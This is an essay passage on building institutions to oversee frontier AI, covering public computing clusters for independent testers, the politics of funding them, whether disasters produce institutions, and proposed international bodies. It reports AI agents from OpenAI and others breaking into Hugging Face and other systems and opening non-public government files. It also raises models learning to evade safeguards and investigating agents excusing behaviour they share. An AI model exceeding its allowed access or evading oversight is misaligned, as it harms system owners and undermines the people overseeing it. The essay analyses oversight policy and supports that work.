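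Germany's parliament contracts out its technical advice to a research institute in Karlsruhe, and the parties' representatives agree on the topics. Transformer notes that Germany published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's launch. The Dutch equivalent, the Rathenau Institute, sits inside the national academy of sciences.

These arrangements avoid several of OTA's weaknesses. Outside institutes do not add to a parliament's staff, so a party that promises to cut legislative staff has less reason to target them. Short briefings reach members who would never commission an 18-month study. In countries with coalition governments, most parties expect to be in power at some times and out of it at others. Topics chosen by agreement are also hard to portray as one party's project. European parliaments may feel less threatened by advice because ministries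 draft most of their laws, whereas Congress writes its own.

None of this guarantees that an office will keep its funding. Denmark has coalition governments too, and its Board of Technology was admired abroad for involving ordinary citizens in its assessments. The Danish government stopped funding it in the early 2010s, and it survived as a private foundation that has to find its own clients.

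## Whether anyone will fund computing power for the public interest

The most recent request to revive Congress's technology office was for $6 million. Governments have committed far more to public computing. New York and its partners are putting $500 million into Empire AI, which serves the state's universities, and Britain has set aside more than £2 billion. This spending is hard to explain if nobody with power gains from creating public institutions for AI. Part of the explanation may be that the computers mostly serve scientists and companies, and only occasionally people who check AI developers.

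### Why outsiders need their own machines

Anyone can send questions to a commercial model over the internet, and much outside research is done this way. But the company can see the questions, limit how many a researcher sends, or close the account. Its terms may forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards. It may also update the model from one week to the next, so a second team that repeats a test may get a different answer even if the first team's work was sound. A group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips has none of these problems.

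Researchers can answer some questions only by training models themselves. Watney's example of changing expert advice was about whether training a model on alignment research makes it better at evading safeguards. An outside group could test this by training the same model with and without that material. Chance affects every training run, so the group would need several runs of each kind. If one modest model cost $50,000 to train (an invented figure), five of each kind would cost $500,000, and a sceptic could still object that a larger model might behave differently.

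Computing power does not give researchers access to companies' own models. A university with thousands of processors still can't examine the weights of OpenAI's Astra, read its training records or test a version that OpenAI uses only internally. It has to study open-weight models instead, and it is doubtful that the results apply to the companies' best models, which are trained with secret methods.

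### Clusters, public models and reserved time

Most public schemes are shared research clusters, large computers that many teams book time on. Sharing spreads the cost and suits almost any project, but teams have to wait their turn. More than 300 projects were waiting for Empire AI's newest machine when it opened in August, according to the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026). A tester with a deadline like SecureBio's four days can't wait for the next round of applications.

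A government can also pay for a model of its own. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They published the model's parameters and training code and documented its training data, which the leading companies almost never do. A researcher who finds that Apertus gives dangerous advice can look for the source in the training data. But Apertus is much weaker than the best commercial models, so researchers can learn little from it about what those models can do.

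Building a model to match them would tie up a country's public computers. Britain aims to have 420 exaflops of public computing by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Dawn supercomputer gets sixfold boost thanks to £36m funding injection*. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) That is twenty times its 2025 capacity, which was therefore about 21 exaflops. Training a model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have occupied all 21 for 55 days at full speed, or more than five months at a more realistic third of full speed. No other project could have used the machines during that time.

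UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is trying a cheaper route by spending £60 million on two university laboratories. One will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and the other will look for ways for AI to learn without vast central computers. If either succeeds, outsiders will need less public computing.

Public computing would be most useful for oversight if some of its time were reserved for safety tests. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the government promised it priority on the new public machines. To avoid leaving chips idle, operators can fill the reserved time with ordinary jobs that save their progress regularly, then interrupt those jobs when a tester needs the machine. A state could reserve time on an existing cluster by changing its booking rules, without buying anything.

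### What governments have built

The United States has run its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot since January 2024. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead a center to operate it (MeriTalk, *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*). Britain's equivalent began with £250 million for two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*).

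| Scheme | Money | Capacity or use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | Federal funds and contributions from more than 25 private partners | More than 800 projects | Pilot, with no permanent basis in law |
| CalCompute (California) | None in the 2026 state budget | None yet | Report on existing resources due 1 January 2027 |
| Empire AI (New York) | $500 million, public and private | More than 130 projects on its first machine; up to 15 megawatts planned | Second machine running; permanent site due in late summer 2028 |
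| AI Research Resource (Britain) | £250 million at first; more than £1 billion pledged to expand it | More than 350 projects on Dawn by January 2026 | Running and growing |
| AI factories and gigafactories (EU) | €20 billion planned for gigafactories, much of it private | 19 factory sites chosen by late 2025; about 100,000 advanced chips planned for each gigafactory | Announced in 2025, to open in stages |
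| Apertus (Switzerland) | Public research funds | Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, free to download | Released in September 2025 |

An announced machine may arrive late or not at all. The British government and its predecessor argued at length over whether anyone had allocated the money for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In August the University at Buffalo expected workers to finish Empire AI's permanent building by the end of 2027. In November the university's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) gave late summer 2028 as the date it would be operating. The dates could both be right if installing the machines takes months, but late summer 2028 is a long wait for researchers who want to study this year's models.

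Public schemes are far smaller than the companies' spending. Amazon planned to put about $220 billion into capital projects in 2026, Fortune reported in July. The British government's £2 billion for public computing (about $2.7 billion), a figure from DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), has to last for years. At its planned rate, Amazon would spend that much in four and a half days. The EU's gigafactory plan is larger than Britain's but relies on private investors for much of the money.

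This gap matters a great deal for building a public rival to the leading models, but much less for checking them. METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Empire AI's second machine cost $40 million, enough to cover the computing for about a hundred such inquiries. Oversight is mainly short of access and staff, and a government could close the gap in computing for it fairly cheaply.

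### Who gains from a public computer

Taxpayers share the cost of publicly funded computing power, and the benefits go to groups that know how to lobby for them. James Q. Wilson called this client politics, and it is roughly the reverse of the politics of an audit law.

Empire AI's new home in Buffalo shows who the clients of public computing projects are. It is a $74.5 million project, and its developers were looking for local contractors in October, according to Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026). Nvidia's chips power Empire AI's second machine. Tom Secunda, who chairs Empire AI, said at the groundbreaking that universities have less money than they used to. The state university's chancellor said the project would help New York attract and keep leading researchers (both quoted in WXXI News' *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s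 North Campus* (2026)). Governor Kathy Hochul held a shovel at the ceremony, publicity that an auditor's report doesn't give a politician.

President Biden's executive order on AI provides a better test, because it led to both the NAIRR pilot and the proposed rule on reporting safety tests. After Trump revoked the order, the rule went no further, but the pilot continued, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The pilot already had users by then, while the rule was only a proposal. Even so, the pilot had hundreds of research teams behind it, whereas the rule would have imposed a duty on about five companies.

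California's SB 53 followed a similar course at first. To answer opponents' objections, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. They kept CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, without committing money to it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes the CalCompute provisions take effect only if lawmakers fund them. In May 2026 the state left CalCompute out of its budget.

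The federal bill, the CREATE AI Act, has also stalled. It would make NAIRR permanent and give researchers access to AI models on agreed conditions, along with places to test AI systems in cooperation with NIST. It has two Democratic and two Republican sponsors in the Senate, a House version from Obernolte and the Democrat Don Beyer, and support from two large technology trade groups. But Congress had not passed it by December, so it too is likely to lapse.

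Organised beneficiaries help, but they don't guarantee a budget. Congress may feel little urgency about NAIRR because the pilot runs without a statute, and users who already have computing time lobby less hard than users who have lost it. New York may have moved faster than California because the Simons Foundation, a private charity, paid for Empire AI's first machine, so the state was adding to something that already worked. Another possible reason is that New York wants AI researchers that California already has. Two states are too few to separate these explanations.

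When the money failed to arrive, an independent group formed a consortium with the state's approval that includes researchers from seven California universities and from organisations such as Empire AI (StateScoop, *California researchers are mapping public AI resources*, 2026). Volunteers can map the state's existing computers but can't buy new ones. Xavier Becerra, who will be governor from January, supported funding CalCompute during his campaign.

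### Oversight or industrial policy

Most of this money is officially for science and economic growth. Empire AI's users are working on surgical tools, farming, lung cancer and weather forecasts. The British government's announcement about Dawn mentioned cancer vaccines, climate models and shorter waiting times. A British plan in June 2026 paired the national supercomputer with support for domestic companies that design AI chips, according to ServerNews' *Великобритания потратит $1 млрд на ИИ-суперкомпьютер с британскими чипами* (2026).

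The National Science Foundation's newest programme, which has the same emphasis, will spend $100 million on up to ten regional hubs for "AI-enabled scientific discovery". The agency will pay for coordination and training, while states, universities, donors and companies supply the computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in NSF's announcement that partners "who share in the benefits of discovery" would pool their resources. That is a good reason to expect contributions to these hubs, but it applies poorly to safety testing, which also benefits people who paid nothing.

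New York has gone furthest in connecting computing to oversight. The testing center at Binghamton University will have $30 million from donors led by Secunda and $25 million from the state university system, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. The center is meant to work alongside Empire AI's machines. Its $55 million is about a ninth of what New York and its partners are putting into Empire AI, so oversight is a small part of the state's effort.

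On 16 November, California published a report by four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, that recommends making CalCompute a publicly owned resource on which independent researchers could test advanced systems. The panel proposes funding it with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay their auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

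The surcharge would probably raise very little. If five developers each paid $1 million for an audit, a 10% surcharge would bring in $500,000 a year. That would cover one inquiry on the scale of METR's, or about an eightieth of the price of Empire AI's second machine. While audits remain voluntary in California, the surcharge would also make them more expensive for the companies that choose to have one. The panel wants the state to make audits compulsory, which would solve that problem and raise more money. But CalCompute would then have to wait for a law requiring audits, and the industry has already kept that requirement out of one bill.

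Daniel Romo, who directs the volunteer consortium, agrees with the panel about independent testing but told StateScoop that it was "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". He cares more about giving communities some control over AI. People who mainly want oversight might do well to accept his priorities, because a computer that a state buys for cancer research can also run safety tests, and a coalition of hospitals, universities and builders is more likely to get it bought than a handful of evaluators. The evaluators would still need to secure reserved time on the computer and the staff to use it. The plan for CalCompute includes expert staff to run the platform and help its users, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

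### Donated chips and credits

OpenAI gave METR the $400,000 of computing for the Hugging Face inquiry as credits to run an OpenAI model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Credits that can be used only for an investigation are less tempting than the cash that METR refuses. The gift does not seem to have made METR much more lenient, since its report still embarrassed OpenAI. But the AI agents that did much of METR's analysis might have overlooked or excused behaviour that they shared with the agents under investigation.

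Public schemes depend on gifts too. Some of NAIRR's resources come from its private partners, and California's statute lets the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute if the university houses it, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. In October, a new company called National Compute, backed by chip makers and cloud providers, planned to give $100 million in credits to the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for speeding up science with AI, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relayed a Politico report. The gift would equal the whole federal budget for the regional hubs.

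How much a gift matters depends on its form and on who gives it. A donor can't easily take back chips installed in a university's own building, but credits run out and the donor decides whether to renew them. By then a research group may have written its software for that supplier's system and have to either pay to keep using it or rewrite the software for another. A frontier developer has more to lose from a critical finding than a charity does. Nvidia falls between them. It sells to nearly every developer, so a scandal that slowed the whole industry would hurt it, but it has less reason to protect any one company's chatbot.

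Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk. DSIT presented the new AMD chips at Cambridge partly as a way to diversify the technology in Britain's public machines. Some California colleges are setting up their own data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT while continuing to work with commercial providers (Echelman, 2026, *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*). California's state agencies, by contrast, have been able to buy Anthropic's Claude for their daily work at half price since June. The same government will approve the auditors who may one day examine Anthropic.

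Evaluators could avoid the most awkward gifts of computing for little money. The computing for METR's inquiry cost the equivalent of 4% of CAISI's annual budget. If a public fund had paid for it, METR could have used a model from one of OpenAI's competitors, or run an open-weight model on a public cluster and kept the evidence off any company's servers. The open-weight model would probably have been less capable, and METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the logs.

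## Whether only a disaster brings institutions into being

METR's inquiry, the White House Accord and the embedded evaluators all came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. People had proposed outside checks on AI companies for years, with little result. Several writers had expected institutions to follow a crisis. Chesterman concluded in Just Security that unless governments and companies had different incentives, everyone would have to wait for a crisis. He pointed out that governments negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) while the world still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI had produced no comparable evidence of its destructive power.

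Researchers at Chatham House also think lasting governance of AI may appear only when a crisis makes inaction clearly more damaging for politicians than cooperation.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that international bodies designed before political incentives shift will fail, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. Negotiators might start with deepfakes and copyright, then find two years later that their leaders care about weapons, which would reopen every compromise they had reached. Leicht thinks this nearly happened to the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on products and almost collapsed once AI became a matter for heads of government.

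Leicht's main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The First World War had ended years earlier, but the victors kept building battleships to compete with one another. They stopped when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for a bigger navy. No new disaster caused that change, so the treaty supports Leicht's claim about incentives better than it supports the idea that only a disaster brings institutions into being.

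### Shocks that led to institutions

In autumn 1937 an American company, Massengill, sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The company had not tested whether the medicine was safe, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. President Roosevelt signed a new drug law in June 1938, less than nine months after doctors reported the first deaths.

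Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, but makers of dubious remedies had spent five years weakening and delaying it. The deaths ended the delay and led Congress to add the law's most important clause to a mostly finished text. That clause created the modern system by requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The IAEA took much longer to create. Its statute took effect in July 1957, almost twelve years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1946, when memories were freshest, the United States proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, but the Soviet Union was still building its own bomb and refused. Talks succeeded only after President Eisenhower suggested a more modest agency in 1953. By then the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and both powers could offer other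 countries civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs. The agency did not inspect the superpowers' own arsenals. Chesterman is probably right that the memory of Hiroshima helped, but the change in what the two powers could gain seems to have mattered more.

The Washington Naval Treaty came three years and three months after the armistice of 1918. It capped the total tonnage of battleships, with Britain and the United States equal and Japan at three-fifths of their level. It created no organisation and provided for no inspectors, since navies could count one another's battleships, which took years to build in well-known shipyards. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

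Other shocks led to new institutions faster. The American accounting board that followed Enron and the nuclear industry's own institute after Three Mile Island each took less than a year to set up. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Within about a month the Pentagon's research agency had paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up a team to coordinate responses to such attacks. Nobody had died, but the agency had the money and didn't need a vote in Congress.

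### Shocks that led to nothing, and institutions that needed none

A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Diplomats spent years in the 1990s drafting an inspection system, which the United States rejected in July 2001. A few months later someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and the United States still opposed the system.

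A shock can also fail to produce a law within a single country. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers. The following April, a bill to require them won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. Congress passed no major gun law until 2022. An AI audit law would also need 60 votes in the Senate.

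| Shock | What followed | Time taken | Did rival states have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet worm, 1988 | Emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon | About a month | No |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Eight months | Yes, but without inspections |
| Poisonous medicine, 1937 | US drug law | Under nine months | No |
| First World War, to 1918 | Washington Naval Treaty | Three years and three months | Yes, but without inspections |
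| Atomic bombings, 1945 | IAEA | Almost 12 years | Yes, with inspections of other countries |
| School shooting, 2012 | No major federal gun law until 2022 | Nine and a half years | No |
| Anthrax leak, 1979 | No inspection body | None so far | Yes, with inspections |

The quick successes came where one government or industry could act alone, or where rivals could cooperate without revealing secrets. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and the pattern depends on which cases are chosen.

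Governments have also created institutions without a disaster. Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because clerks had to copy messages by hand at many borders. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, was created in 1988 after almost two decades of international scientific assessments, according to a scholar quoted in *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for AI bodies. Britain, the United States and the European Union set up their AI testing offices in 2023 and 2024, when AI had caused no disaster. Fear of a disaster may have been enough, which would contradict the crisis thesis.

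People who argue that only a disaster brings institutions into being usually start with a famous institution and look back for the shock that preceded it, so they miss the disasters that changed nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20 years with a disaster and 80 without, and that it founds one institution in eight of the years in each group. It then founds an institution in 40% of the disaster years and 10% of the others. A disaster makes a new institution four times as likely, but most disasters lead to none, and half of the institutions are founded without one.

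Long delays between a shock and an institution add to the problem. If a shock counts as the cause of anything that happens within 12 years, almost every institution can be attributed to one.

### The incidents of 2026 and the official response

More cases became public after the intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in July and August. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government website for health statistics, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. In December, Robert Trager wrote in Foreign Affairs that agents from Google and the Chinese company Tencent had also hacked into systems.

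None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, so they resemble the internet worm more than the poisonous medicine. But they involved several companies within a few months, and they showed behaviour that researchers had mostly seen in experiments. The table lists the main official responses and when officials or legislators began work on each.

| Date in 2026 | Response | When the work began | Legal force |
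|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | EU powers over general-purpose AI models take effect | Before July (AI Act of 2024) | Binding |
| 3 August | White House declares its testing framework final | Before July (June order) | Voluntary |
| 9 September | California signs laws on AI verifiers and auditors | Before July | Binding on auditors; developers need not hire one |
| 21 September | UN scientific panel publishes a brief on the attack | After, by a panel that already existed | Advice |
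| 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries call for control of frontier models | After | None |
| 25–26 September | US and China announce an AI dialogue and incident channel | After | None |
| 29 September | White House Accord | After | Voluntary |
| October | Super Intelligence Force begins work | After | Advice |
| 9 November | Governments and seven companies back a declaration in Paris | After | No sanctions |
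| 23 November | UN Secretary-General asks for a framework within a year | After | None |

Every binding measure in the table began before July, and everything officials have started since is voluntary or advisory. This fits the view that a crisis speeds up existing plans, but it is weak evidence because a binding law takes longer to write than a declaration. California might also have passed its laws without the incidents, since its legislature had revived the bill on verifiers in January. The EU's powers took effect on a date set years earlier.

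Congress has not finished its response. Lee and Hedlin wrote in October, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that the FRONTIER Act and a separate incident-reporting bill had stalled. No federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The Super Intelligence Force may recommend such a duty, but somebody else would have to make it enforceable.

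If Congress moved as quickly as it did on drugs in 1938, it would act by about April 2027, after the new members take their seats, so it is too early to count 2026 for or against the thesis. An anxious public might have pushed harder if people had died. Or the incidents may have become ordinary, as Leicht feared when he wrote that governments would get used to AI progress and respond less to each new warning.

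### Proposals for an international body

Every country faces some risk from a dangerous model, wherever a company trains it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of international body that could help.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Model for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists agree on about risks and benefits | IPCC | Little research to rely on; political pressure |
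| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and perhaps check compliance | IAEA and the international civil aviation body | Getting states to join; keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Systems that help can also harm |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers and computing together to study safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from them |

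A scientific commission requires little of governments, and the UN already has one, but a body that checks compliance requires much more. In 2021 Chesterman proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA, which would share the benefits of AI in return for promises not to turn it into a weapon. He later listed reasons to doubt the comparison. Inspectors can track uranium, while "AI" covers thousands of different systems, and a dangerous one may be cheap to build and easy to hide. Treaty organisations also leave out private companies, which now control most of the technology. Chesterman thought governments would have to either include companies in decision-making or break them up.

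Trager, who also helped write the 2023 proposals, sees little hope of a binding treaty for now. He proposes a new international body to set standards, like the boards that write rules for global banking. National regulators would apply its standards at home, so no foreign inspector would need to see a model.

Many governments want something of this sort. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, asked UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach agreed thresholds. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it, including Albanese. The United States, China, Britain, France and Italy did not. Stubb said he would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the United Nations but would keep other options open so that nobody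 rejected the idea because of the UN's name, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

At the Paris meeting, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, agreed to report known risks and plan ways to shut a model off. Evaluators' less sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French government's statement gave no timetable or penalty, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain, which had not signed September's call, took part and plans to raise the subject when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

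One UN body responded quickly to the Hugging Face attack. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the attack, warning that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). On 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack, the panel published a brief on what had gone wrong. It described failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response, and recommended combining several layers of safeguards, as Common Dreams reported in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

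The panel could respond this fast because it already had members and a mandate. But its numbers, such as the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages and files, match those METR published in August, so it seems to have relied on an investigation that OpenAI permitted. The panel can explain incidents that others have investigated but has no power to investigate one itself.

At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The UN has planned an informal meeting on the subject for 15 December and a larger dialogue for May 2027.

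### Why Washington and Beijing resist inspection

China refuses to open model weights and training processes to outsiders, and Leicht adds that even modest disclosures, such as a model's size or how much computing went into it, reveal something about strategy. China would also have to let outsiders look at its chip imports, including chips smuggled past American export controls. Earlier agreements on civilian technology mostly avoided this problem because they didn't require anyone to share security secrets.

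The United States, which can regulate its companies at home, also has little to gain from a treaty. Leicht doubts that smaller countries could persuade it otherwise, since they do not want to lose access to American chips and models.

A crisis could persuade governments to accept inspections. Suppose that under inspections each government would lose secrets worth 10 to it and gain information about its rival worth 6, so both refuse. If an accident in a rival's laboratory made that information worth 15, both would accept. They would also accept without an accident if they found a way to check compliance that revealed secrets worth only 4. Research on less intrusive inspection is therefore an alternative to waiting for a disaster. Leicht doubts that it will be enough, because governments this suspicious may distrust even a method that works.

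The US and Chinese governments have chosen something closer to the Cold War hotline. After President Xi visited Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, in which the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue".

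Progress since then has been slow. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal. It is unclear whether the exchange both sides had promised for November took place.

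Other disputes continued. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Xi asked for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's account of the meeting mentioned more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

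An incident channel is also harder to use than a military hotline. A president using a hotline usually knows what his own missiles are doing, but Lee and Hedlin point out that neither government currently gets the information from its AI companies that it would need to warn the other. China's government has more power over its companies than the American government has over its own, and it has recently required safety tests and protections against loss of control. But it divides oversight among several ministries and has no specialised body like CAISI. A useful international channel would therefore require domestic reporting rules first, which either government could write without the other's consent.

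### Plans made before the crisis

Waiting for a disaster is obviously harmful if the disaster is large, and Chesterman notes that waiting may also make the technology harder to control. Early on, governments can control a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and control has become slow and expensive. The philosopher David Collingridge described this problem around 1980.

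The usual answer is to design the institution now and adopt it when politicians are ready. If voters pay attention to a disaster for six months, a bill that takes a year to write will arrive too late, but an existing draft that needs three months of changes can still pass. Leicht agrees with this much. He recommends having narrow proposals "in the drawer", in separate parts that leaders could adopt individually at an emergency summit. Freedman and Hadfield did something similar for domestic legislation in August, when they used the July incidents to promote the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors had drafted in June.

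Leicht's model for such an agreement is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had the support of Russia and China as well as the United States. He also warns that hurried agreements can be bad, citing the Treaty of Versailles, where leaders eager to punish Germany ignored their experts. The Iran deal was fragile, since Trump withdrew the United States from it three years later.

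The drug law is the best historical evidence for preparing early, because Congress already had a bill and the FDA had inspectors who recovered nearly all the unsold medicine. Similarly, outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face attack within weeks in 2026 only because groups such as METR and Redwood already existed. By contrast, the export controls on Anthropic that June were improvised. They applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality at login, so everyone lost access for 18 days, Biometric Update noted.

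But having a plan ready does not ensure that people will agree to it. The United States had a detailed proposal for controlling atomic energy in 1946, diplomats had a nearly finished text on biological inspections in 2001, and senators had a bill on gun background checks in 2013. All three failed shortly after a disaster or shortly before one. Preparation seems to help when politicians want to act and lack time, but much less when somebody with a veto still expects to lose from the result.

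A fair test would list disasters in many industries, including those that led to no new institution, and record whether a written plan for one existed beforehand. The results would support the view that plans help if disasters with a plan produced institutions more often, and if those institutions resembled the plans. Researchers would have to account for people writing more plans where they already expect support.

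If Congress responds to another serious AI incident by passing something close to the FRONTIER Act or the CAISI bill within a year, preparation will have mattered. If both bills lapse in January and a later Congress starts over or passes nothing, it will have mattered less. The simpler test for the US–China channel is whether either government uses it to report its own accident before the other finds out.
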